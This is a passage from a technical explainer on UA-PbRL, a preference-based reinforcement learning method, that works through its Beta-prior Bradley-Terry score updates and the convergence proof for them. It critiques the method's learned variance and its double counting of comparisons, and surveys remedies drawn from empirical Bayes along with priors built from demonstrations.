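For example, suppose the data contain a single comparison, in which a wet-floor run with a Beta(1, 1) prior beat a corridor run with a Beta(8, 2) prior. Both scores start at 0, and the program updates the corridor run first. The corridor and wet-floor scores are 0.98 and 0.90 after one round, 1.08 and 1.06 after two, and both converge to log 3, or 1.10. The corridor run's score ends below its prior peak of 1.39 because it lost, and the wet-floor run's score rises because it beat a strong opponent. If both had started with Beta(1, 1), the wet-floor run would have ended at 0.53 and the corridor run at −0.53. An informative prior on one trajectory therefore also changes the scores of the trajectories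 that annotators compared with it.

### Why the updates converge

Theorem 4.1 of the UA-PbRL paper states that these updates converge to the maximum of the MAP objective from any starting point, if a maximum exists. The theorem assumes that the strengths have a geometric mean of 1, or equivalently that the scores sum to zero.

The proof adapts the one that Newman gives for maximum likelihood. It considers a program that changes one strength at a time. Let f(λ) be the part of the objective that depends on this strength, and let N and M be the numerator and denominator of the update rule. The inequality log x ≤ x − 1, applied to each game, leads to

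f(λ_new) ≥ f(λ_old) + (λ_new − λ_old) · (N/λ_new − M)

The rule sets λ_new = N/M, so the last bracket is zero and the update raises the objective unless the strength stays the same. The objective has an upper limit, so the increases must shrink toward zero, and the strengths stop changing only at the maximum.

Xu and colleagues apply the same inequality to the games against the imagined opponent, weighted by α and β. Newman had noted that the proof covers one fictitious win and one fictitious loss per trajectory. Xu and colleagues' theorem extends it to priors that differ between trajectories and weight wins and losses unequally.

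As with Newman's prior, the objective has exactly one maximum when α and β are positive, even if the two conditions in the theorem don't hold. This is because each prior term curves downwards as a function of r and goes to minus infinity in both directions, and the log-likelihood never curves upwards. The scores at this maximum need not sum to zero, as the example with two scores of 1.10 shows.

The proof applies to updating one strength at a time, but the published rule updates all strengths at once from the previous round's values. Under that rule, two trajectories that have each beaten the other once would swap strengths forever if there were no prior. With Beta(1, 1), each new strength is a weighted average of the opponent's strength and 1, and the swapping dies out. The theorem does not cover simultaneous updates with other priors or larger sets of comparisons.

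### How the prior changes the score and its variance

The MAP estimate is the peak of the posterior, and the curvature at the peak indicates how uncertain the score is. Consider a trajectory whose opponents all have a score of 0. Let a be its number of wins, real and fictitious together, and b its number of losses. Apart from a constant, the log posterior is

a·r − (a + b) · log(1 + exp r)

Its first derivative is a − (a + b)φ, which is zero at φ = a/(a + b), so the estimate is r = log(a/b). Its second derivative is −(a + b)·φ(1 − φ), which equals −ab/(a + b) at the peak. For a normal distribution with variance v, the second derivative of the log density is −1/v. Matching the two gives

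Var(r) ≈ (a + b)/(ab) = 1/a + 1/b

Suppose a corridor run and a wet-floor run have each lost one game against an average opponent. The wet-floor run has a Beta(1, 1) prior, so its totals are one win and two losses, which give a score of log(1/2) = −0.69 with a variance of 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The corridor run has a Beta(8, 2) prior, so its totals are eight wins and three losses, which give a score of log(8/3) = 0.98 with a variance of 1/8 + 1/3 = 0.46. Although the two runs have the same record, the model predicts an 84 per cent probability that an annotator would prefer the corridor run. The corridor run would have to lose five more games before its score fell to 0.

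The approximation underestimates the variance when there are few games. The exact variance of the log odds under a Beta(a, b) distribution is ψ′(a) + ψ′(b), where ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. *Scaling limit of linearly edge-reinforced random walks on critical Galton-Watson trees* (2021) applies this formula to random walks. The formula gives 2.29 for the wet-floor run and 0.53 for the corridor run, so the approximation understates the variance of the wet-floor run by about a third and also how much the two runs differ.

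An informative prior moves the estimate and narrows the posterior. Both effects are largest when there are few comparisons, as the table shows. The table's values are based on the approximate variance and a score of 0 for every opponent.

| Observed record | Score, Beta(1, 1) | Variance, Beta(1, 1) | Score, Beta(8, 2) | Variance, Beta(8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No games | 0.00 | 2.00 | 1.39 | 0.63 |
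| 1 loss | −0.69 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| 5 wins, 5 losses | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 50 wins, 50 losses | 0.00 | 0.039 | 0.11 | 0.036 |

After one loss, the choice of prior changes the score by 1.67 and reduces the variance by more than two thirds. After 100 games, these effects shrink to 0.11 and 7 per cent. The reduction in variance is justified only if the fictitious games are as reliable as real ones, because eight wins that the prior model wrongly assigns to a run narrow the posterior as much as eight that reflect annotators' judgements.

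When the opponents have other scores, each game adds p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the trajectory's predicted probability of winning. An even game adds 0.25, but a game with p = 0.95 adds only about 0.05, because its result is rarely surprising. Comparing a good run with an obviously bad one therefore barely reduces the uncertainty about either score.

In the earlier example, where the wet-floor run beat the corridor run, both runs ended with a score of 1.10. The approximate variance, which accounts for uncertainty about the other run's score, is 0.49 for the corridor run and 1.68 for the wet-floor run. The scores alone give a policy no basis for choosing between the routes, but a cautious policy that also uses the variances would take the corridor.

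## How are the prior and the reward model trained together?

UA-PbRL trains the two networks in sequence. It trains the prior model until it converges and freezes it, so errors in the rewards don't affect it. It then trains the reward model on scores that depend on the prior model's α and β.

### The algorithm step by step

After training the prior model, the program goes through all the trajectories in the preference dataset many times. For each trajectory τ, it carries out five steps:

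1. The reward model outputs a mean μₜ and a standard deviation σₜ for the reward at every time step t.
2. The program draws a reward for each step from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The discounted sum is the sampled score r⁰(τ).
3. The prior model outputs α and β for the trajectory.
4. The program applies the MAP update rule K times, starting from the sampled scores, and gets a refined score rᴷ(τ).
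5. It adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the squared error [rᴷ(τ) − r⁰(τ)]².

The reward model is a causal transformer, so its output for a step can depend only on that step and earlier ones. To sample a reward, the program draws ε from a standard normal distribution and computes μₜ + σₜ·ε. Because all the randomness is in ε, the program can compute how the sampled reward changes with μₜ and σₜ and train both. The network also has dropout layers, which randomly switch off units.

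The annotators' choices affect the reward model only through the refined score. Suppose a wet-floor run with a Beta(1, 1) prior has won one comparison, against an opponent whose score stays at 1. If the sampled score is 0, the update rule raises it to 0.90 in the first round, 1.04 in the second and 1.06 in the third, almost exactly the maximum. The squared error then pulls the network's score for this run from 0 towards 1.06.

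The hyperparameters that Xu and colleagues list do not include K. In Newman's tests, MAP estimates took 82 rounds to converge for a set of photographs with an average of 54 comparisons each, 2,200 rounds for a pack of wolves with about 1,400 each, and 6,000 rounds for a season of American football with about 2,200 per team. Convergence was slower with more comparisons per competitor, probably because only the two fictitious games per competitor fix the overall level of the scores. Segments with a handful of comparisons should need far fewer rounds. Training can also converge with a small K, since each pass through the data starts from the scores the network has already improved.

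Training in sequence is simple and takes fairly little compute. When Xu and colleagues applied the method to the language model Llama-3-8B, the prior model and the reward model each took about two hours to train on eight A800 processors. Each epoch of policy training took about six hours.

The drawback is that mistakes in the prior are permanent. Suppose the prior model gives Beta(8, 2) to a run that looks like the corridor runs until the last second, when it hits a shelf. The annotators' choices lower the run's score, but the same eight fictitious wins raise it again in every pass.

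*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) also describes training in sequence, but its two stages use different evidence. Offline preferences first turn an uninformed prior over the reward parameters into an informed one, which is then updated with newly collected preferences. This second stage isn't possible when the only data is a fixed log.

### Where the standard deviation comes from

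UA-PbRL's cautious policy depends on σₜ being large where there is little evidence about the reward. Xu and colleagues explain how the network could learn this. For each trajectory, the program samples several scores and refines each one. After a fixed number of rounds, the refined scores have not quite reached the maximum, so they still differ. The paper treats them as distinct points within the posterior, and the network learns how large σₜ should be from the posterior's variance. Larger α and β make this variance smaller.

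The paper does not test this explanation directly, and the analysis below of its printed loss suggests that the explanation is wrong. The analysis compares the wet-floor run from the example above with a corridor run that has a Beta(8, 2) prior and the same single win. For each run, the program samples two scores, 0 and 2, and refines both. The table shows the remaining gap between the two scores and the approximate standard deviation of the posterior.

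| Prior | Gap after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.28 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 1.26 |
| Beta(8, 2) | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 0.79 |

The stronger prior closes the gap faster, as Xu and colleagues expect. But the gap depends on the number of rounds, which is unrelated to the width of the posterior. If the opponent's score were 0, both samples would reach the maximum in a single round, and the gap would be zero however many comparisons the run had.

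Even a wide gap would not teach the network a large σₜ. Write the sampled score as m + s·ε, where m is its mean and s its standard deviation. Near the maximum r*, the K rounds leave a fraction c of each sample's distance from r*, so the refined score is r* + c·(m + s·ε − r*). The average squared error is then

(1 − c)² · [(m − r*)² + s²]

This is smallest when m = r* and s = 0. If the program treats the refined score as a fixed target, as is usual, the derivative with respect to s is 2(1 − c)s, and training still pushes s towards zero. Random variation in the opponents' scores only adds a constant to the error. Stopping the updates early therefore slows the fall in s but doesn't prevent it.

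Xu and colleagues took the idea of a normal distribution for each reward from *PEARL* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2023), which transfers preference labels from one robot task to another. About a quarter of the transferred labels are wrong. PEARL's loss compares the annotators' choices with Bradley-Terry predictions from both sampled and mean rewards. The loss is a convex function of the difference in scores, so random variation raises its average, and the network can lower it by reducing the variance. Liu and colleagues warned about this problem and expected the variance to end up close to zero, so they added a penalty that applies whenever the entropy of the reward distribution, which grows with log σ, falls below a chosen level. With this reward model, the average success rate across their tasks was 78 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a model with single-valued rewards. UA-PbRL's printed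 loss has no such penalty.

Still, the trained networks output different standard deviations. In the first grid world, σₜ is at most 0.003 along the safe route and mostly between 0.07 and 0.09 in the risky region. The difference probably comes from how often the network trained on similar inputs. If each visit lowered s by 1 per cent, 37 per cent would remain after 100 visits and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The safe runs are nearly identical, so training on one also lowers σₜ for the others.

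This would make σₜ small where data are plentiful, as intended, but for a different reason. Going from 100 to 1,000 comparisons reduces a posterior's standard deviation only by a factor of about 3. Doubling the number of passes through the data would lower σₜ further without adding any comparisons.

The values in the first grid world look too small to be posterior standard deviations. If the noise is independent between steps, eight steps with σₜ = 0.003 give a segment's score a standard deviation of 0.0085. An evenly matched game adds at most 0.25 to the curvature of the log posterior, so a standard deviation that small would require about 55,000 games. The most-compared segment had 1,277 comparisons, and counting would give it about as many fictitious games. The other two grid worlds are less clear because σₜ along the safe route is mostly between 0.01 and 0.04, which could match a posterior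 based on several hundred games or more.

Xu and colleagues also varied how often the risky segments won, from 60 to 80 per cent of comparisons. The gap in mean reward between the risky and safe regions grew, but the gap in standard deviation stayed about the same. They conclude that the uncertainty comes mainly from the offline dataset. The result fits their explanation, but differences in training frequency would explain it equally well, because changing the win rate does not change how often the network trains on each region.

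Dropout may also contribute. If the dropout layers stay active during sampling, they add variation whose size depends on the dropout rate, which the paper does not list. The fixed number of training epochs may contribute too, because σₜ may still be decreasing when training stops.

The error that remains after training can be a good measure of uncertainty. In random network distillation, one network learns to copy the outputs of another that has fixed random weights, and the remaining error indicates how unfamiliar an input is. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for infinitely wide networks, the expected squared error matches the variance of an ensemble of separately trained networks, up to a constant factor.

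But after full training this error is zero at every training input, whether it appeared in the data once or a thousand times. By analogy, a leftover σₜ could show that the loading ramp is unlike anything in the log, but after full training it would not distinguish a run with one comparison from a run with fifty.

The difficulty extends beyond squared error. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) studies networks that output a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability. It proves that the loss functions proposed for such networks do not favour faithful representations of epistemic uncertainty. A follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concludes that no meaningful loss function of this kind seems to exist.

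### Letting reward errors reach the prior

Training both networks on UA-PbRL's squared error would fail, because the prior model could reduce the loss to zero whatever the annotators had chosen. It could do this by setting α/β equal to exp r⁰(τ) and making α + β very large. The fictitious games would then outweigh the real ones, and the refined score would equal the sampled score.

The MAP objective also fails, and how it fails depends on whether it includes the prior's normalising constant. With the constant, training can always raise the objective by narrowing the prior around the current score. The prior's peak density over scores is 0.25 for Beta(1, 1), 0.88 for Beta(10, 10) and 2.8 for Beta(100, 100), and it keeps growing as the parameters increase. Programs often omit the constant because it does not depend on r. Each trajectory's prior term is then α·log φ + β·log(1 − φ), which is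 never positive and approaches zero as α and β approach zero, so training removes the prior by shrinking them.

### Maximising the marginal likelihood

Statisticians avoid these failures by averaging over the scores instead of choosing the best ones. Let θ be the parameters of the prior. The marginal likelihood is the probability of the comparisons after averaging over all the scores that the prior allows:

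p(D | θ) = ∫ p(D | r) · p(r | θ) dr

*Intelligent Exploration for User Interface Modules of Mobile App with Collective Learning* (2020) uses this objective to learn from pairwise preferences between app designs. Its prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that usually assign similar values to similar inputs. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) describes maximising the marginal likelihood as the common way to set such a prior's parameters.

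For example, suppose five trajectories have each been compared with the average trajectory four times and won 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 of those comparisons. If they share a Beta(η, η) prior, the marginal likelihood is highest at η = 1, because Beta(1, 1) makes all five records equally likely. A larger η would make the records near the middle more likely and the extreme ones less likely.

Estimates from so few trajectories are very sensitive to the outcomes. If all five had won two games, the marginal likelihood would keep rising with η, and the prior would narrow to a single point at φ = ½. If each had won either all its games or none, the best η would be zero, which gives a flat prior over scores.

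Giving each trajectory its own parameters makes the problem worse. The marginal likelihood is an average of the likelihood over the prior, so it cannot exceed the likelihood's maximum. The best prior for a single trajectory therefore puts all its probability on the φ that best fits that trajectory's own record. For example, after one loss against the average trajectory, the marginal likelihood is β/(α + β), which approaches 1 as α approaches zero and the prior collapses onto the data. A network that outputs α and β could cause the same collapse if it were flexible enough to treat each trajectory separately.

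UA-PbRL avoids this collapse because its prior model does not maximise the marginal likelihood over α and β, and the KL penalty keeps its output close to Beta(1, 1).

According to *Gaussian Process-based Spatial Reconstruction of Electromagnetic fields* (2022), a program can maximise the marginal likelihood by gradient ascent or by expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. First, it keeps θ fixed and computes the posterior over scores. Then it chooses the θ that makes the average log prior under this posterior as high as possible. For a shared Beta prior, the second step means solving

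ψ(α) − ψ(α + β) = the average of log φ
ψ(β) − ψ(α + β) = the average of log(1 − φ)

where the averages run over all trajectories and their posteriors. The scores and the prior therefore influence each other in every round.

Most of the computation goes into the integral, which has no exact solution for Bradley-Terry comparisons. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012), which infers rewards from observed behaviour, uses the Laplace approximation. This method replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centred on its peak, then estimates the integral by multiplying the peak's height by a measure of its width. A narrower prior makes the peak higher but also thinner, so narrowing the prior no longer raises the estimate without limit.

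Expectation propagation, which approximates the contribution of each observation separately, is usually more accurate. *Predictive Approaches For Gaussian Process Classifier Model Selection* (2012) cites a comparison of both methods with Monte Carlo sampling, which is more exact but slower. In that comparison, expectation propagation was the best choice when sampling was too slow.

For a Gaussian process, both approximations use a matrix with a row and a column for every segment, and the computing time grows with the cube of the number of segments. The 2,000 comparisons in one of Xu and colleagues' mazes could involve 4,000 segments, so computing a single determinant would take about 20 billion operations. The program would have to repeat this whenever θ changed. When θ has only a few components, an engineer can instead try several values and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons,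 though those comparisons can't be used for training.

The reward model doesn't need a separate output for σₜ. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) computes the mean and variance of a trajectory's reward from the posterior.

### Averaging over possible priors

Maximising the marginal likelihood selects one θ and then treats it as known. Hierarchical Bayes gives θ a prior of its own, a hyperprior p(θ), and infers θ together with the scores:

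p(r, θ | D) ∝ p(D | r) · p(r | θ) · p(θ)

Caron and Doucet treated the shape parameter of their prior on racing drivers' scores in this way. A typical program alternates between drawing scores given the current θ and drawing a new θ given the current scores, often thousands of times. The final estimates average over these draws, so uncertainty about the prior adds to the uncertainty about the scores.

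Newman considers Bayesian methods too slow to be competitive because they usually need this kind of sampling. Sampling one shape parameter is manageable, but sampling all the weights of a prior network takes a great deal of computation.

The hyperprior can also decide the result when there is little data. If all five trajectories in the example had won two games out of four, the marginal likelihood would level off as η grew. With a flat hyperprior over all positive η, the posterior would then not be a probability distribution because its total would be infinite. A proper hyperprior solves this, but it also determines how large η is likely to be. The 2012 paper on inverse reinforcement learning uses a flat hyperprior but keeps only the peak of the posterior over θ, which is equivalent to maximising the marginal likelihood.

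### Sharing a latent variable

Variational models can train everything in the same gradient step. Variational preference learning, a method from 2024, uses an encoder network to turn a set of comparisons D into a distribution q over a latent vector z, which summarises the preferences of the person who made them. The reward model takes z as an extra input. Training maximises

E_q[log p(D | z)] − κ · KL(q(z | D) ‖ p(z))

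where p(z) is a standard normal prior and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update changes both networks, so errors in the predicted preferences do reach the encoder. This costs little more than training an ordinary reward model, because there is no integral to approximate separately and no inner loop.

The typical failure is posterior collapse, in which the reward model does not use z and the encoder's output stops depending on the comparisons. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports this collapse in this method. The encoder separated two types of users on a simple dataset about pets, but on more complex datasets with two or four types, all the users merged into one cluster.

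They also reversed every choice a user had made and passed the reversed choices to the encoder. When the encoder was based on the language model Llama-3.2-3B, the mean of z changed sign, as it should. When it was based on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the output barely changed, so z contained no information about the user's preferences.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. Noisy feedback makes z unreliable early in training, so the reward model learns not to use it. The reward model also receives the complete text of each response, which is often enough to predict the preferred one. The second cause would probably affect a version of UA-PbRL in which z summarised a trajectory, because the reward transformer already receives every state and action.

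Kim and Kim reduce collapse by adding a loss term that pushes the encoder to reverse the mean of z when the choices are reversed. An engineer could check a Beta prior similarly, by reversing all the comparisons and retraining the prior model. If the model's output depends on the annotators' choices, α and β should swap for every trajectory.

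## Does learning the prior from the same comparisons count the evidence twice?

UA-PbRL estimates its prior from the comparisons D and then multiplies that prior by the likelihood of D. Xu and colleagues write the prior as p₀(φ | D) and train the prior model to approximate the posterior p(φ | D). By Bayes' rule, this posterior is proportional to p(D | φ) · p(φ), so it already contains the likelihood. Multiplying by the likelihood again gives

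p(D | φ)² · p(φ)

and every comparison counts twice.

### Three wins and two losses

Suppose a trajectory has won three comparisons and lost two, all against opponents of average score. Starting from Beta(1, 1) and counting the data once gives totals of four wins and three losses. The estimate is φ = 4/7, or 0.571, and the approximate variance of the score is 1/4 + 1/3 = 0.58. The counting version of UA-PbRL turns the record into a Beta(4, 3) prior, then adds the same five comparisons again. The totals are now seven wins and five losses, so φ = 7/12, or 0.583, and the approximate variance is 0.34.

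Double counting barely changes the estimate, but it cuts the variance by 41 per cent without any new comparisons. If each game were counted once, the trajectory would have needed six wins in ten games to reach the same result. With long records, double counting halves the variance, so an interval that should contain the true score 95 per cent of the time contains it only about 83 per cent of the time.

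Double counting also distorts estimates from short, one-sided records. After a single win, the score is 0.69 if the win counts once and 1.10 if it counts twice. After ten wins and no losses, the scores are 2.40 and 3.04. Double counting undoes part of the shrinkage the prior was meant to provide, where that shrinkage is most needed.

Counting the comparisons twice lowers the variances but keeps their order. The variance falls from 1.00 to 0.67 for a run with one win and one loss, and from 0.039 to 0.020 for a run with 50 of each. A policy that just picks the route with less uncertainty would make the same choice, but one that trades reward against variance would take more risk. In UA-PbRL, the reward model's standard deviation σₜ probably doesn't follow the posterior variance, so double counting probably affects the policy mainly through the scores.

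### What the printed objective learns

In continuous tasks, the prior comes from a network, and the amount of double counting depends on its training objective. For a trajectory with w wins and l losses, the correct objective is

w · E_q[log φ] + l · E_q[log(1 − φ)] − κ · KL(q ‖ Beta(1, 1))

where κ is the weight of the KL penalty. Apart from a constant, this equals −κ times the KL divergence from q to Beta(1 + w/κ, 1 + l/κ), so it is highest when q is that distribution. With κ = 1, the result is Beta(1 + w, 1 + l), exactly as in counting. Xu and colleagues set κ to 0.1, which would give Beta(1 + 10w, 1 + 10l). Each comparison would then count ten times in the prior and once more in the likelihood. For the record of three wins and two losses, the final variance would be 0.07, an eighth of the correct value.

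The printed objective instead subtracts the average of log φ for each loss, so wins and losses enter only through their difference, w − l. Fifty wins and 50 losses cancel, and the network's best output is Beta(1, 1), the same as for a trajectory that nobody has compared. If wins outnumber losses, the best output is Beta(1 + (w − l)/κ, 1), so losses lower the first parameter but never raise the second. If losses outnumber wins and κ = 0.1, the objective has no maximum.

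The printed objective also averages over comparisons where the correct objective sums over them. If a program averages over all of a trajectory's comparisons, w and l become the shares of wins and losses, and the number of comparisons no longer affects the objective. The table shows the best output under each version with κ = 0.1, assuming that every trajectory has its own free α and β.

| Record | Correct loss term, summed | Correct loss term, averaged | Printed loss term, summed | Printed loss term, averaged |
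|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 win | Beta(11, 1) | Beta(11, 1) | Beta(11, 1) | Beta(11, 1) |
| 1 loss | Beta(1, 11) | Beta(1, 11) | no maximum | no maximum |
| 3 wins, 2 losses | Beta(31, 21) | Beta(7, 5) | Beta(11, 1) | Beta(3, 1) |
| 50 wins, 50 losses | Beta(501, 501) | Beta(6, 6) | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1) |
| 300 wins, 200 losses | Beta(3001, 2001) | Beta(7, 5) | Beta(1001, 1) | Beta(3, 1) |

Even with the correct loss term, averaging gives α + β = 12 fictitious games whether a trajectory has had one real comparison or 500. They have little effect on a trajectory with 500 real comparisons but outweigh a single one. A trajectory that has won its only comparison ends with 12 wins and one loss, counting the fictitious games. Its score is 2.48, compared with 0.69 under Newman's prior, so averaging inflates a score that the prior is supposed to restrain.

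Read more strictly, the printed notation averages the wins and the losses separately. The two terms then cancel for any trajectory with at least one of each, so a record of 99 wins and one loss would also give Beta(1, 1). This analysis covers only the printed equation. The code that Xu and colleagues released may use the correct loss term and may sum instead of averaging.

The loss of the sample size is a known problem. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, studied evidential deep learning, in which a network outputs the parameters of a distribution over probabilities. They proved that a wide class of averaged objectives, including the correct one above, pulls the network towards a fixed target that doesn't depend on the number of samples. When they trained such networks on increasing amounts of real data,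 accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. They conclude that these networks are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which uses Beta distributions to model clicks on ranked results, accepts the approach as a heuristic and adds an entropy term and early stopping to keep the distributions from collapsing to points.

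### Pooling similar trajectories

Xu and colleagues expect α + β to be larger where similar trajectories have many comparisons. Their objective doesn't favor this, even with the loss term corrected and the comparisons summed, because it applies the KL penalty once per trajectory.

Suppose the network cannot distinguish between 100 corridor runs, each with one comparison, and 80 of them won while 20 lost. It must give them all the same α and β, so the objective contains 80 wins, 20 losses and 100 penalties. Its maximum is at Beta(1 + 80/(100κ), 1 + 20/(100κ)), which is Beta(9, 3) for κ = 0.1. A wet-floor run unlike any other, which won its only comparison, gets Beta(11, 1). The priors reflect that corridor runs win less reliably, but the parameters sum to 12 in both cases, even though the first prior is based on 100 comparisons and the second on one.

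### The case for reusing the data

Statisticians have estimated priors from the data for decades, an approach called empirical Bayes, and have argued for as long about whether it counts the data twice. In *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) share Dennis Lindley's objection that it does. They add that it treats the estimated prior as if it were known, which makes the resulting intervals too narrow.

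But they also give the best defence, which they credit to I. J. Good. If the data determine the prior's parameters precisely, as they typically do when many items share a few parameters, using the single best values gives nearly the same result as hierarchical Bayes. Suppose 1,000 trajectories with five comparisons each share one Beta(α, β) prior. The program estimates two numbers from 5,000 comparisons, and each trajectory supplies 0.1 per cent of them. Removing one trajectory's record would hardly change its prior, so counting that record again in the likelihood does almost no harm.

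The prior can also differ between items if a model predicts it from their features. Ignatiadis and Wager (2019), in *Covariate-Powered Empirical Bayes Estimation*, did this for films with few ratings. Their method predicts a film's average rating from its year, its genres and its number of ratings, then combines the prediction with the observed average:

estimate = [A/(A + v)] · observed + [v/(A + v)] · predicted

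Here v is the variance of the noise in the observed average, and A is the variance of true ratings around the prediction. They estimate A from the predictor's errors on films it was not trained on. A poor predictor makes large errors, so A is large and the prediction has less influence.

They used the ratings of a tenth of the users in the MovieLens dataset, which covers 27,000 films, to estimate each film's average rating among the rest. Their method had the lowest error, and its advantage over the raw averages came from films with few ratings. The features help, for example, with science-fiction horror films, which tend to get low ratings. A shared prior pulls the rarely rated ones up towards the average of all films, whereas the learned prior pulls them further down. In a second test, on crime rates in 2,118 American communities, the method had 32 per cent less squared error than raw rates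 from samples of 200 residents.

This is close to what UA-PbRL is meant to do, with trajectories in place of films. It is good evidence that a prior learned from features can improve estimates, but weaker evidence about uncertainty, because both tests measured only the error of the estimates. Gu, Ignatiadis and Shaikh (2025) note in *Reasonable uncertainty* that applied empirical Bayes studies rarely report uncertainty for such estimates. When they added it to earlier work on detecting discrimination, some findings did not hold up.

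### How far the defence covers one prior per trajectory

The amount of double counting depends on how much of a trajectory's prior comes from its own comparisons. If a network pools 200 similar corridor runs, each run supplies about half a per cent of the evidence for its own prior. A wet-floor run unlike any other supplies nearly all of that evidence, so its prior does little more than repeat its own comparisons. Double counting is therefore worst for the unusual, rarely compared runs that UA-PbRL is meant to treat with caution.

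A large network can also assign different priors to runs that should share one. Polson and colleagues warn that priors fitted with neural networks still give intervals that are too narrow when the sample is small relative to the complexity of what the network must learn. Xu and colleagues' maze experiments use 2,000 comparisons and a transformer with 256 units per layer as the prior model.

The prior's width must also reflect how much similar items differ, which UA-PbRL's objective doesn't measure. Suppose 100 runs look alike to the network. In one dataset, each run has one win and one loss. In another, half the runs have two wins and the other half have two losses. Maximising the marginal likelihood of a shared Beta(η, η) prior would give a very narrow prior for the first dataset and a very wide one for the second. UA-PbRL's objective contains 100 wins and 100 losses in both cases, so even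 its corrected, summed form gives Beta(11, 11) each time. The objective approximates a posterior for a typical run, whereas empirical Bayes would estimate the spread across runs. Ignatiadis and Wager estimate that spread, but they use a single variance, A, for all items and leave a variance that depends on the features to future work.

Pooling also causes double counting that doesn't depend on a run's own record. The reward model, like the prior model, gives similar runs similar outputs. If it gives the 100 corridor runs above the same score, their 100 Beta(9, 3) priors add 1,200 fictitious games to that score, although annotators made only 100 comparisons. The refinement step in UA-PbRL treats the scores as separate and never computes a joint variance, but a method that computed one from these priors would greatly underestimate it.

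### Remedies

An engineer can split the comparisons, using some for the prior and the rest for the likelihood. If the prior gets two of the three wins and one of the two losses, counting gives Beta(3, 2). The remaining win and loss update it to Beta(4, 3), the same result as counting every comparison once. Splitting leaves less data for each stage and makes the scores depend on how the comparisons are split. Cross-fitting reduces this dependence by swapping the halves and averaging the two sets of scores. *No Free Lunch* (2025) describes cross-fitting as a standard solution to a related problem, in which using the same data to tune an estimator and to measure its variance makes the variance look too small.

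Leaving out only a trajectory's own comparisons wastes less data. The engineer divides the trajectories into ten groups and trains ten prior models, each on the comparisons that involve no member of one group. Each model then supplies the priors for the group left out of its training. With random pairs, each model can use 81 per cent of the comparisons, because both trajectories in a pair must lie outside the group. Overlapping segments belong in the same group because they share some behaviour. For Llama-3-8B, one prior model took about two hours to train, so ten would take up to 20 hours.

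Corridor runs would keep almost the same prior under this scheme. An isolated wet-floor run should return to Beta(1, 1), since no other run provides evidence about it, but nothing in the objective ensures this. Shen and colleagues cite a warning that networks of this type can output arbitrary parameters for inputs unlike their training data. The engineer would need to check α + β on unfamiliar runs, or train the network to output Beta(1, 1) for them.

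Down-weighting keeps all the comparisons in both stages but makes each count for less. If every comparison counts as half a game in each stage, the example has a Beta(2.5, 2) prior, and the likelihood adds 1.5 wins and one loss, which again brings the totals to four and three. In the corrected, summed objective, this means setting κ to 2. UA-PbRL sets κ to 0.1, which gives the comparisons more weight instead of less. Down-weighting takes little computation, but it is crude because it also discards half the evidence for corridor runs, whose priors come almost entirely from other runs.

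None of these changes accounts for uncertainty about α and β themselves. To estimate that uncertainty, the engineer can train several prior models on random subsets of the comparisons and see how much their outputs differ. A wet-floor run with a single win might get Beta(11, 1) from the models that saw its comparison and a quite different prior from the others, which would show how little evidence supports its prior. Shen and colleagues tested a version of this idea on image classifiers, training one final network to reproduce the spread of outputs across the whole set. The final network's epistemic uncertainty shrank as the data grew, but the method requires training many networks.

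A prior learned from outside data avoids the reuse altogether, as long as the comparisons in the likelihood played no part in producing it.

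## What other data can supply the prior?

The prior can come from a demonstration, such as someone steering the robot to its dock once, or from the unlabelled log, which records how the robot moves. Earlier projects may also provide comparisons for other tasks, comparisons by other people, or a finished reward model. Each source has its own bias, and a few hundred new comparisons must be able to correct it.

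Whether preference data can overrule an earlier source depends on how the method uses that source. Some methods state a prior, a probability distribution whose width determines how much evidence is needed to overrule it. Suppose earlier data suggest that a run beats the average trajectory 80 per cent of the time. An engineer who trusts this estimate a little might state Beta(8, 2), and one who trusts it a lot might state Beta(40, 10). Both priors put the run's score at 1.39. After 20 straight losses to opponents at score 0, the first prior gives a score of −1.01 and the second gives 0.29.

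Other methods use the earlier data only to choose a network's starting weights. The network may also start with a score of 1.39 for this run, but how far the score falls after 20 losses depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps. Engineers rarely choose these settings to control that drop, and the starting weights don't include a measure of uncertainty.

### Demonstrations

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, built DemPref, which turns demonstrations into a stated prior. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or distance from an obstacle. A trajectory's score is then r(τ) = w · Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) lists the features summed over the steps and w lists their weights. At first, every w of length 1 or less is equally likely. The method models the demonstrator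 as someone who tends to show high-scoring trajectories:

P(τ | w) ∝ exp[ρ · w · Φ(τ)]

The number ρ sets how much a demonstration counts. After n demonstrations, the prior over weights is

p₀(w) ∝ exp(ρ · w · [Φ(τ₁) + … + Φ(τₙ)])

Each comparison then multiplies this density by the Bradley-Terry probability of the annotator's choice. Because the prior is over w, it gives a score to every run with known features, including runs that nobody has compared. One demonstration along the dry corridor changes the expected scores of all the corridor runs.

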